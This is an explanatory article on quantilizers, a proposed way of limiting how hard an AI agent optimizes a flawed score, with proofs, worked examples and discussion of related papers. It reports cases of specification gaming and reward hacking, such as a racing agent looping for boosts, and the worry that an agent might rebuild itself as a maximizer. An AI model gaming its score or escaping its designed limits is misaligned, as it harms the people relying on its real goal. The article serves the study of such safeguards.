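# Are quantilizers too weak to be useful? The objections and the replies

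## What a quantilizer is, and why it is called too weak

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that ranks a collection of ordinary actions by a score and picks one at random from the top few per cent, instead of searching for the single best action. The collection might be, for example, the actions a human might choose in the same situation. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed the design in 2015 to limit the damage when the score is wrong. The agent deliberately passes over higher-scoring actions, and critics doubt that it would be strong enough to be worth having.

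### The trouble with maximizing a score

Designers can rarely write down everything they want from an AI system, so they give it a score they can compute, such as profit, points in a game or distance walked. The score tracks the real aim well enough on ordinary behaviour, but stops doing so when the system tries hard to raise it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

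*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists some well-known cases. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost over and over, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Others got free energy from errors in the simulated collision physics.

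Suppose an agent has a hundred plans, and its score is roughly right for ninety-eight of them and far too high for two. If it picks at random, it lands on an overrated plan 2% of the time, but if it picks the top score, it does so almost every time, because overrated plans tend to score highest. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, says that choosing the highest-scoring plan amounts to searching for the plan with the largest upward error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that how much harm follows depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that when the tail is long, so that very large errors can occur, optimizing the measure can make the real goal worse off.

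### The definition

The *proxy utility* U is the score the agent can compute. The *true utility* V is what the designers want, which the proxy captures only in part. The *hidden cost* of an action, c = U − V, is the amount by which the proxy overrates it. In the basic theory, c is never negative, so the proxy never underrates an action.

The *base distribution*, written γ, assigns a probability to each action that the designers regard as normal and safe enough. It is usually a model of what a human would do. The letter k is an upper limit on the average hidden cost of actions drawn from γ. There is some reason to hope that k is small when γ comes from people who also wrote the score. Carey argues in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

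A *maximizer* takes the action with the highest U. An *imitator* ignores U and draws an action from γ. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions by U, takes the top ones that together hold a fraction q of the probability in γ, and draws one of them with the same relative odds as in γ. With q = 1 it is an imitator, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer limited to actions that have nonzero probability under γ.

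The fraction q is measured in probability, so a large family of bizarre actions that humans almost never take fills very little of it. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. With ten equally likely actions and q = 0.25, the best two each get a probability of 0.4 and the third gets 0.2. The list can contain single actions or whole *policies*, which specify what the agent does in every situation. Carey describes one practical approximation, which is to collect human demonstrations of a task, rank them by the proxy, and train a system to imitate only the best of them.

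For example, a trading program might have ten plans, all equally likely under γ, with scores from 1 to 10. Every score is accurate except the 10. That plan makes part of its profit by upsetting the market for everyone else, a harm of 8 that the score leaves out, so its true utility is 2. The imitator picks each plan with probability 0.1, the maximizer always picks the plan that scores 10, and a quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks between the plans that score 9 and 10 with equal probability.

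| Agent | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true utility | Expected true utility if the hidden harm were 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.2) | 9.5 | 4 | 5.5 | −15.5 |
| Maximizer | 10 | 8 | 2 | −40 |

With a hidden harm of 8, the quantilizer does better than both the maximizer and imitation, even though it takes the bad plan half the time. A gentler setting of q = 0.4 would do better still, because it would draw from the top four plans and its expected true utility would be 6.5. With a hidden harm of 50, the quantilizer still loses less than the maximizer, but imitation easily beats it, and no setting of q below 1 would change that. The value of quantilizing therefore depends on how fast the score climbs near the top and how much hidden harm ordinary actions carry, both of which vary from task to task.

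### The cost bound

The guarantee behind the design is that a q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof is short. Write p(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Actions inside the top fraction have p(a) = γ(a)/q. Actions below it have p(a) = 0. The action on the border gets the leftover, which never exceeds its own γ(a)/q. So for every action,

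p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now multiply both sides by the hidden cost c(a), a step that keeps the inequality pointing the same way because c is never negative, and add up over all the actions:

Σ p(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a) ≤ k/q.

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. Since V = U − c, its expected true utility is at least its expected score minus k/q. In the trading example, k is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so the expected hidden cost can be at most 4. It reached exactly 4 because the example is the worst case, where all the hidden cost falls in the top fraction.

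Most of the appeal is that the proof doesn't require anyone to know which actions are bad. Suppose a human would choose some disastrous action once in a million times, and the proxy scores it highest. A maximizer would take it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it at most once in 10,000. A quantilizer never takes an action to which γ gives zero probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe and nobody has to inspect the apples.

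The strength of the selection can be measured in *bits of selection*, log2(1/q), which is the number of times the agent has cut the field in half. Keeping the best half is one bit, the best tenth is about 3.3 bits, and the best one in 1,000 is about 10. Each additional bit doubles the ceiling on hidden cost. Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score under the same limit on cost.

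But the bound is a multiple of the base distribution's cost, so it gives little assurance if γ is itself dangerous or if nobody can say how large k is. *Embedded Agency* raises both worries and also objects that q is easy to adjust. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents this as a convenience, because users who tolerate more risk can keep a smaller percentage of actions and get a more effective agent. *Embedded Agency* treats it as a hazard, because lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The cost bound gives some support to the second view, since the score is visible at every setting but by definition leaves out the hidden cost.

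### Where the idea came from

Taylor first set out the proposal in a post dated 28 September 2015, according to LessWrong's *Quantilization*, and then in a paper for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI-16, a large AI conference. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The utility function supplies new ways of reaching good results, and γ keeps the agent to predictable ones. One example in the announcement is a system meant to reduce cancer. A carelessly written utility function might rank highly a plan to lower the cancer rate by raising the rate of another fatal illness. If γ gives that plan a very low probability, a quantilizer will seldom choose it.

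The paper's subtitle describes quantilizers as "a safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization". MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where everyday actions tend to turn out very good or very bad. LessWrong's entry still describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something to build.

MIRI presented quantilizing as a precise form of *satisficing*, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Satisficing is hard to define precisely, though it sounds safe. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with an AI tasked with painting one car pink. If its utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, the AI may still go to absurd lengths to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. If it instead accepts any plan with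 an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can choose a modest plan, but it can also choose an extreme one or build a maximizer to do the job, because those plans meet the threshold too. Stuart Armstrong made the point about maximizers in the title of an October 2011 post, "Satisficers want to become maximisers", which is listed in the index of LessWrong's *Mild Optimization*.

A threshold does not specify how the agent should choose among the plans that pass. A quantilizer draws from them in proportion to their probability under γ, so an extreme plan that passes is still about as rare, relative to the others, as it was in ordinary behaviour. Likewise, if people seldom hand the job to a maximizer, a quantilizer is unlikely to do so, though it still could. Gillen, who defends the general approach, concedes that a quantilizer that modifies itself or builds a successor might end up creating a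 maximizer.

### The objection and the reply

"Too weak" covers several complaints. The first is that random choice wastes ability, because an agent that can tell which of its good plans scores best will usually carry out a different one. The second is that a few bits of selection add little, since even the best of 1,000 ordinary plans is one that an ordinary person might have had. The third is that quantilizers handle long tasks badly. An agent that selects afresh at every step multiplies its possible harm each time, while one that selects once for the whole task can apply very little selection to each part. The fourth is that important tasks need actions no human would take. Arbital adds that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer would seem to aim short of them. The fifth is that competitors will not accept the loss of capability, and Gillen agrees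 that a limit on capability will be tempting to bypass.

The main reply is that designers can tune q to what the agent knows about the true utility. A *reliability bound* is a limit on how wrong the agent's estimate of that utility is, on average over γ. Designers can tune q so that the agent selects harder as this bound gets tighter.

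## What the proofs say about performance under a limit

Tuning q answers the objection that quantilizers are too weak only if quantilizers are the right agents to tune. Taylor proved that they are the best choice under one kind of limit. If designers require that no possible hidden harm grow by more than a factor of 1/q, no agent earns a higher expected score than the q-quantilizer. Anyone who objects to the lost ability is therefore objecting to the limit, and the right limit depends on how much the designers know about the errors in the score.

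### No other strategy scores higher under the same limit

Let p be any strategy, meaning any assignment of probabilities to actions. Taylor's requirement is that for every hidden cost c that is never negative,

Σ p(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The designers don't know c, so the inequality has to hold for every possible cost, including one that equals 1 on a single action a* and 0 everywhere else. For that cost the left side is p(a*) and the right side is γ(a*)/q, so p(a*) ≤ γ(a*)/q. Since a* could be any action, a strategy that meets the requirement can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as γ does. The proof of the cost bound showed that this cap implies the limit on cost, so the two conditions are equivalent.

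The remaining problem is to distribute a total probability of 1 across the actions, with at most γ(a)/q on each action a, so that the expected score is as high as possible. The best strategy fills the highest-scoring action to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the probability runs out. If a strategy leaves room on one action while putting probability on a worse one, moving a little probability from the worse action to the better one raises the expected score without breaking any cap. Apart from ties, the q-quantilizer is the only strategy that can't be improved this way.

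This answers part of the complaint that random choice wastes ability. An agent that always takes the same action gives it a probability of 1, which the cap allows only if γ gives that action a probability of at least q. If ordinary behaviour is so spread out that no action reaches q, every deterministic agent breaks the limit, so designers who object to the randomness are objecting to the limit itself.

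The theorem also covers *best-of-n*, a common method with language models that draws n samples from γ and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an action only if at least one of the n draws produced it, so it takes no action more than n times as often as γ does. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, and best-of-n cannot have a higher average score than that quantilizer. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten averages about 0.91 and the 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95.

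Each value of q gives the best expected score possible under a particular guaranteed limit on hidden cost. In the earlier example of a trading program with ten plans, the best expected score is 5.5 if hidden cost may not grow at all, 8 if it may double, 9.5 if it may grow fivefold and 10 if it may grow tenfold. The first doubling adds 2.5 points, while going from fivefold to tenfold adds half a point. Returns diminish like this in general. Relaxing the limit lets the agent move probability from the actions at the cut-off to the better ones above it, and the cut-off rises as q shrinks, so each move gains less.

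### Choosing q from the average error

Designers need a way to choose a point on the frontier, and in January 2016 Taylor restated the problem in a way that provides one. Suppose the designers know only that the absolute difference between U and V averages at most k over actions drawn from γ. The agent picks a strategy, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst true utility that the bound permits. The agent may also decline to act, which has a value of zero.

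The opponent never makes V higher than U on any action, because that would use up permitted error and help the agent. So the error is again a hidden cost that is never negative. Placing a cost c(a) on an action uses γ(a)·c(a) of the allowance and takes p(a)·c(a) from the agent, so each unit of allowance does p(a)/γ(a) units of damage. The opponent does best by spending everything on the action where that ratio is largest. If the largest ratio is 1/q, the damage is k/q, and the strategy guarantees

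expected score − k/q.

Among strategies with the same largest ratio, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score. The best strategy overall is therefore a quantilizer for some q, or doing nothing if even the best quantilizer guarantees less than zero.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* generalizes this reasoning. An infrafunction works like a set of utility functions, where a plan's value is the lowest that any function in the set assigns to it. An agent with such a goal has no reason to remove its own randomness, however capable it becomes, because a predictable choice would have a lower worst-case value. This partly answers Gillen's worry that a quantilizer might rebuild itself as a maximizer, but only if the agent values plans by their worst case. An agent that values U, and chooses at random only because its designers programmed it to, would still gain by removing the randomness.

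Now suppose the scores of plans drawn from γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q runs from 1 − q to 1 and averages 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − k/q.

Shrinking q raises the expected score at a steady rate but raises the possible cost faster and faster. Setting the derivative of the guarantee to zero gives a best setting of q = √(2k), where the guarantee is 1 − √(2k). For k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1, the expected score is 0.95, the hidden cost is at most 0.05, and the guarantee is 0.90. Imitation guarantees 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. The highest possible score is 1, so the quantilizer is within 0.10 of it. A plan can be worth more than 1 only if its true value exceeds its score. If k reaches 0.5, the best setting is q = 1 with a guarantee of zero, and for larger k the agent should do nothing.

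Some tasks have a few plans that are far better than the rest. A standard model for them is the Pareto distribution. With exponent 2 and minimum 1, a fraction 1/x² of plans score above x, so half of them score below about 1.4, one in 100 scores above 10, and one in 10,000 scores above 100. The top fraction q averages 2/√q, and the guaranteed value is

2/√q − k/q.

The best setting is q = k², which gives a guarantee of 1/k. If k = 0.1, then q = 0.01. The expected score is then 20 and the hidden cost is at most 10, so the guarantee is 10, compared with 1.9 for imitation.

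| q | Even scores: expected score | Even scores: guarantee (k = 0.005) | Pareto scores: expected score | Pareto scores: guarantee (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.495 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.495 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | −4.0 | 63 | −37 |

The expected score rises at every step down the table, but the guarantee rises and then drops sharply, and only someone who knows k can tell where the drop begins. *Embedded Agency* identifies this hazard in an adjustable q.

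The quantilizer multiplies the guarantee by about five on the Pareto task and by less than two on the task with evenly distributed scores. But scores on the Pareto task have no upper limit, so an agent that knew the true utility could beat 10 by any margin. Whether the quantilizer is weak on that task depends on whether we compare it with imitation or with such an agent.

These guarantees assume the worst placement of the errors. If errors are placed at random, the outcome can be much better, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang's warning about long-tailed errors still applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the favourable case for an agent that keeps the top fraction by proxy score, where selecting harder keeps helping because very large values of the real goal are more common than very large errors. In the Pareto example, a score of 50 could reflect a superb plan or a huge error, and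 a k of 0.1 allows errors to make up half the average score of the top 1%.

### When ordinary actions have unseen benefits

The basic theory treats the score U as an overestimate. Carey asked what happens when actions may also have benefits that U leaves out. An action's *unseen value* is the value U leaves out, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm. Carey requires the unseen value of actions drawn from γ to average at least −k. Hidden benefits on some actions can therefore offset hidden harms on others, which Taylor's January 2016 version does not allow.

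Suppose unseen value can never exceed some amount b, while harms have no limit. Quantilizing then has the best guarantee, which is

expected score − k/q − b·(1 − q)/q.

In the proof, each action's shortfall is b minus its unseen value. The shortfall is never negative and averages at most k + b under γ, so the ordinary cost bound applies to it. With b = 0 the formula reduces to Taylor's guarantee. Even a modest b weakens the guarantee considerably. In the example with even scores and k = 0.005, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.1 raises the best q from 0.1 to about 0.46 and lowers the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.64. Once hidden benefits can reach 0.495, about what an average plan earns, the best setting is q = 1, which makes the quantilizer an imitator.

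If instead harms cannot exceed some amount m but benefits have no limit, quantilizing loses its advantage. A maximizer guarantees the top score minus m, and an imitator guarantees the average score minus k. A quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions. An opponent can put enormous benefits on those actions, which satisfies the condition on the average, and put the full harm m on every action the quantilizer keeps. With evenly spread scores and m = 0.2, maximizing guarantees 0.80, the 0.1-quantilizer 0.75 and imitation 0.495. Carey's theorem puts every strategy's guarantee at or below both the maximizer's and the imitator's, but the proof supports only a limit at the larger of the two. That limit is enough to show that, in every case, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee.

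When neither benefits nor harms have a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than γ does and another less often, so the opponent can put a hidden harm on the first and a hidden benefit on the second. For example, γ might be equally likely to choose either of two plans, with a hidden harm of a million on the higher-scoring plan and a hidden benefit of a million on the other. The average under γ is zero, so the condition holds for any k. The imitator also averages zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always chooses the higher-scoring plan and causes a harm of a million. The opponent can make both numbers arbitrarily large, so there is no limit on the harm the quantilizer can cause.

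This doesn't contradict Taylor's result, even though her 2016 version also lets the proxy err in both directions, because she counts the errors differently. She averages their size, so a hidden benefit of a million counts toward the limit just as a hidden harm does, and in the two-plan example her k would have to be a million. From a k that large, the designers would learn not to select at all, but they would get no warning from Carey's k of zero.

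The same mechanism explains MIRI's caveat about very good or very bad everyday actions. If everyday choices have huge side effects that roughly cancel on average, γ looks harmless, but a quantilizer can keep the hidden harms and lose the hidden benefits that offset them.

Carey thinks that a fully general, autonomous agent probably faces this situation, since its actions could do astronomical good or harm. For narrower tasks, Carey leaves the question open and sets four conditions that must all hold. First, a modest improvement on human performance must be enough. Second, the score and the demonstrations must together contain everything that matters. Third, the agent must not make rare but enormous unseen benefits any rarer. Fourth, the score must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. The objection that quantilizers are too weak concerns the first and fourth conditions.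 A quantilizer that failed the second or third would be unsafe.

### Why a weighted sum is not a substitute

A natural alternative is to add the two aims together and take the action with the highest value of

U(a) + λ·log γ(a),

where λ sets how much the agent cares about acting normally. The formula penalizes rare actions, so it seems to do the quantilizer's job without the randomness. The trouble is that it still selects one action. Take 1,000 equally likely plans. The second term is the same for all of them, so the agent simply takes the top score, 1,000 times as often as γ would. If the designers describe each plan in finer detail and count a million equally likely variants, the factor becomes a million. With a continuous range of actions, every single action has probability zero under γ and there is no limit on the damage. A 0.1-quantilizer stays at a factor of ten in all three cases.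 According to Carey, the published methods for combining optimization with imitation were all variations on a weighted sum, and could suffer arbitrarily severe losses from errors in the score.

Applying the penalty to the whole strategy changes the result. Developers often subtract a multiple of the *KL divergence*, an average measure of how far a strategy has moved from γ. The best strategy then spreads probability across actions in proportion to γ(a)·exp(U(a)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats this strategy as the best reply to an opponent who can reduce the utility of any action, but whose own penalty grows exponentially with the size of the reduction. The penalty on Taylor's opponent grows only linearly, so that opponent can concentrate all the harm on one action. An exponential penalty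 makes this far too damaging to the opponent, who instead spreads the harm until every action is worth the same to the agent. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives the worst-case errors for KL and for a wider family of penalties, and these errors differ between penalties. Someone who chooses a KL penalty for worst-case safety is in effect assuming that huge, concentrated errors are unlikely.

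### How the best strategy changes with what designers know

The quantilizer is the best choice when the designers know only the average size of the error. A limit on the average *squared* error is more informative, because squaring gives large errors much more weight. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for language models that choose among sampled answers using an imperfect score. Let ε² be the average squared error over γ, and let C be the ratio of a target strategy's probabilities to γ's, averaged over the target's own choices. The paper proves that every method has some problem on which it falls at least ¼·ε·√C short of such a target. A penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which punishes large ratios to γ more heavily than KL does, matches this bound up to a constant factor. A KL penalty can fail to match it, whatever the penalty's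 strength. Best-of-n comes close if the target obeys a uniform cap on its ratio to γ, as a quantilizer does, and if the designers choose n well.

Quantilizers do well here even though the theorem that favours them no longer applies. For a q-quantilizer, C is 1/q, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the expected hidden cost to ε/√q instead of k/q. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the best q is about 0.046 and guarantees 0.930. The best chi-squared strategy, whose probabilities rise linearly above a cut-off, guarantees 0.933. If the designers knew only that the average absolute error was 0.01, and nothing about its square, they could guarantee only 0.86, so knowing that large errors are rare improves the guarantee far more than replacing the quantilizer does.

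The quantilizer does worse when the designers know only a correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assumed that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under a reference policy, which plays the part of γ. They found the strategy with the best worst case over every true reward that fits. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is

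r·E[U] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E[U]²),

where E[U] is the strategy's expected proxy score relative to the reference policy's, and χ² is its chi-squared divergence from that policy. Apply this to a single choice with evenly spread scores. If r = 0.9, keeping the top 30% guarantees an improvement of about 0.69 standard deviations, and keeping the top 1% guarantees nothing. If r = 0.5, no setting of q guarantees any improvement over imitation. Yet a gentler strategy does: choosing each plan with a probability proportional to its score makes the second term vanish and guarantees about 0.29 standard deviations. The part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the score averages out under a straight-line tilt, but it need not do so under a sharp cut-off. So there are cases where the quantilizer really does give up ability that another equally cautious strategy would keep.

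### What tuning needs

For the error bound in Taylor's 2016 version, a simple test shows whether any selection is worth its risk. Start from imitation and drop a tiny slice of the lowest-scoring actions, with total probability s. The expected score rises by about s times the gap between the average score and the lowest one. The ceiling on hidden cost rises by about s·k. Leaving imitation therefore pays only if

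average score − lowest score > k.

If this first step isn't worthwhile, no later step will be, because returns diminish along the frontier. In the trading example, the gap is 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. A hidden harm of 8 on the worst plan makes k equal to 0.8, which is below the gap, so selection is worthwhile. A harm of 50 makes k equal to 5, which is above the gap, so imitation did better at every setting.

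A task can pass the test and still offer only a small gain. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.52, with k = 0.005. The gap is 0.01, so some selection helps, and the best q is about 0.71. But the guarantee rises only from 0.505 to 0.506. On a task like this, a quantilizer is safe but nearly pointless, and a maximizer would gain almost nothing either.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a more general result of this type. However little information designers convey about the true reward, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A sufficiently capable maximizer would cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carried an astronomical amount of information. The paper calls the favourable result "Goldilocks' Law". It shows that a useful middle setting exists, but not how to find it or that the gain is large.

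Choosing the best q requires a value for k, and the loss from getting k wrong depends on the task. On the task with even scores, designers who believe that k is 0.005 will choose q = 0.1. If k is really 0.05, ten times higher, the guarantee falls to 0.45, the same as for imitation. A smaller error does more damage on the Pareto task, even though selection helps most on steep tasks like this one. Designers who believe that k is 0.1 will choose q = 0.01, and if k is really 0.2, twice as high, the guarantee falls from 10 to zero, while imitation still guarantees 1.8.

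Overestimating k does less harm than underestimating it. If k is 0.1 on the Pareto task and the designers set it at 0.2, they choose q = 0.04 and still have a guarantee of 7.5. If they set it at 0.05, they choose q = 0.0025 and have a guarantee of zero. Designers who are unsure of k should therefore guess high and accept a somewhat weaker agent than the theory would permit if they knew k.

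## Setting the limit from how reliable the goal is

Designers who follow the advice to guess high still need a way to estimate k. Gillen proposed measuring it in a January 2023 post. He grants that choosing at random makes an agent less useful, and looks for the most value an agent can secure given what it knows about its goal. Gillen came across Taylor's method of tuning q from k only days before publishing. His post adds a richer description of the agent's knowledge.

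### The construction

Gillen replaces the single score for each policy a with a probability density, φ(v | a), over the policy's true utility v, which lies between 0 and 1. A narrow density means the agent is nearly sure what the policy is worth. Formally, φ is a distribution over whole utility functions, and φ(v | a) is the density it implies for the utility of one policy. Designers might train φ on examples of people doing a task, each labeled with how well it went.

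Designers then need a measure of how far to trust φ. The *log loss* on a policy is −log φ(V(a) | a). It is low when φ gave the true value a high density, and high when φ expected something else. The reliability bound B is a ceiling on the average log loss over ordinary policies:

E_γ[−log φ(V(a) | a)] ≤ B.

The cost bound works only for quantities that are never negative, and log loss can be negative, because a density can exceed 1. Gillen therefore adds a constant C, the log of the highest density that φ reaches anywhere, which brings every loss up to zero or more. (The post's formula for C has the sign reversed, but the argument needs this version.) The adjusted loss averages at most B + C under γ. Under a strategy that takes no policy more than 1/q times as often as γ does, it averages at most

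(B + C)/q.

Many utility functions satisfy this limit. Gillen judges each strategy by the lowest expected utility that any of these functions gives it, and picks the strategy with the highest minimum. Shrinking q raises the score but loosens the limit, so worse utility functions qualify.

For example, let scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let φ at each policy be a bell curve centred on the score with a standard deviation of 0.05. (The ends of the scale make little difference here.) The peak density is about 8, so C is about 2.08. The adjusted loss is the squared miss divided by 2 × 0.05². If the bell curves are accurate it averages 0.5, which makes B about −1.58. After selection, the squared miss can average at most 0.05²/q. The worst utility function spreads the damage evenly and takes 0.05/√q from every policy the agent keeps, so the guarantee is

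1 − q/2 − 0.05/√q.

The best setting is q = 0.136, with a guarantee of 0.80.

| Width of the bell curves | B + C | Best q | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.93 |

We can set a smaller q when we know the goal better. The first row shows that a loose bound on the same knowledge requires a larger q. Bounds can be very loose in practice. Gillen cites a theoretical upper bound of about 16% on the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier whose real error rate was about 1.8%.

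Gillen lists the constant C as an unsolved difficulty, because it grows when any of φ's predictions is very confident. Suppose the agent in the second row becomes a hundred times more precise about the value of one policy in a million. C rises by 4.6 and B + C rises to 5.1. The larger C also adds 4.6 to the adjusted loss of every ordinary policy, even one whose value φ predicts perfectly, so after selection the squared miss can average at most 2 × 0.05² × (5.1/q − 4.6). The best q rises to about 0.33 and the guarantee falls to 0.60, although the agent knows more than before. A simple repair is to measure each policy's loss from the peak of its own density. The adjusted loss still can't be negative, and its average under γ is at most B plus the average log peak, which designers can compute. This brings the guarantee back to 0.80.

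### Why the best strategy may skip the top scores

When designers know only Taylor's average error, the best strategy is always a quantilizer. Under Gillen's bound, the best strategy sometimes excludes the highest-scoring policies as well as the low-scoring ones. Log loss measures an error relative to the width of the density, so even a large error adds little loss when a policy's value is very uncertain. The worst-case utility function can therefore make such a policy much less valuable than predicted.

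Suppose that in the second row of the table, the top 5% of policies have bell curves four times as wide, at 0.2. The best ordinary quantilizer then has q = 0.30 and guarantees 0.68. A strategy that skips the top 5% and draws from the next 14% guarantees 0.74. In this case, discarding the best-looking policies raises the amount the agent can be sure of, even though it seems to sacrifice more ability.

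One reader of the post argued that the best strategy should still be a rescaled piece of γ, for the same reason that the quantilizer is optimal under the cost bound. This is exactly right with bell curves, so the solution is a quantilizer that selects from a different set.

### Why not believe φ and maximize?

One objection is that, since φ is already a probability distribution, the agent could simply take the policy with the highest expected utility. Gillen and a team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, examined this objection and accepted it in principle. Suppose each policy's score equals its true value plus an error that averages zero. Choosing the policy with the highest score tends to select one whose score is too high. But an agent that maximizes the expected true value given each score has already allowed for these errors, so it gains nothing from further caution if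 its beliefs are right.

The size of the allowance depends on how the errors are distributed. The team drew true values and errors from a family of bell-like curves with equal spread. The expected true value kept rising with the score unless the errors' tails were both heavier than the values' tails and at least as heavy as an exponential curve's. In another example, the typical size of the error varied from policy to policy. A policy with a middling score was the best choice, and the expected true value of a very high-scoring policy fell back toward the average.

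The team answered that agents can't get beliefs this good. Designers find it hard to state the right prior beliefs, exact updating takes too much computation, and the policies that look best usually lie where data are scarce. An approximate belief is itself a proxy for the correct one, so maximizing it brings back Goodhart's law at the level of beliefs. Adding beliefs about the quality of those beliefs only moves the problem up another level.

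A small calculation shows how much can depend on one wrong belief. In this example, the plans' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error in a plan's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of plans and 5 for the other 1%. The agent can't tell which plans are badly measured, and it has plenty of plans at every score.

| Agent | Average true value |
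|---|---|
| Maximizer that knows the share is 1% | 2.3 |
| Maximizer that believes the share is 0.01% | 0.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 0.3 |

The well-informed maximizer picks a plan that scores about 3.3. The misinformed one picks a plan that scores about 4.6, expects a true value of 3.5, and gets 0.6. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets about a fifth less than the well-informed maximizer. Once someone has set q, the quantilizer doesn't need an estimate of the share of bad measurements, but the last row shows that a poor choice of q is as damaging as a wrong belief about that share.

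Gillen later commented that an agent that knows how the errors are distributed should calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile. The argument for caution is that small mistakes about the distribution sometimes change the best percentile a lot. Gillen was also not fully satisfied with the reasons for planning against the worst case, and invited alternatives. The team left empirical tests of soft optimizers against ordinary maximizing for later, so the evidence here for preferring a quantilizer to an agent with imperfect beliefs consists of arguments and toy examples.

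### Why this limit and not another?

Another reader objected that almost any penalty is optimal for some worst-case problem. The KL penalty, for instance, is optimal against its own hypothetical adversary. Proving that a strategy is optimal is therefore of little use until someone shows that the problem is the right one. Gillen agreed, and replied that this problem captures what designers want, which is high value without selecting for overestimates. Its bound also has a clear meaning, and designers can measure it.

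That is a real advantage over a penalty whose strength designers pick by trial and error. But Gillen's bound isn't the only measurable one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a base policy. They maximize the proxy reward minus

λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − r²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under it. A perfect correlation removes the penalty. At r = 0.9 its strength is 0.44σ, and at r = 0.5 it is 0.87σ. The theorem lets designers check that a policy beats the base policy on the true reward, but it doesn't promise that such a policy exists.

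In a traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind recovered about 84% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Training on the proxy with no penalty did about 25 times worse than the base policy. In a pandemic simulator, the best chi-squared penalty recovered only about 16% of the gap. Both percentages are for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which designers wouldn't normally know.

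The objection therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Designers can estimate an average error, a log loss and a correlation, but these lead to somewhat different strategies, so designers have to choose the one their data support best.

### How much data the bound needs

To estimate the bound, Gillen suggests keeping some labelled policies out of training, measuring the loss on them and adding a margin for chance variation. Suppose Taylor's average error is 0.01 over 1,000 held-out policies, and no single error can exceed 1. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.039 to give 95% confidence, so designers must use a k of 0.049. If scores are evenly spread, this raises the best q from 0.14 to 0.31 and lowers the guarantee from 0.86 to 0.69. With 100,000 held-out policies, the margin is 0.004 and the guarantee is 0.83. Sharper inequalities give a smaller margin when most errors are tiny. Log loss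 needs extra care because it has no upper limit unless designers prevent φ from giving any value a density near zero.

Even when tests find no errors, justifying stronger selection takes many of them. If n held-out policies show no error, designers can be 95% confident only that k is below about 3/n. On the task with even scores, the best q is then √(6/n). Justifying q = 0.1 takes 600 tests and justifying q = 0.01 takes 60,000, so each extra bit of selection needs four times as many. The scale also has to include disasters. If a disaster scores zero and ordinary plans differ by only a hundredth of the scale, both test counts rise a hundredfold.

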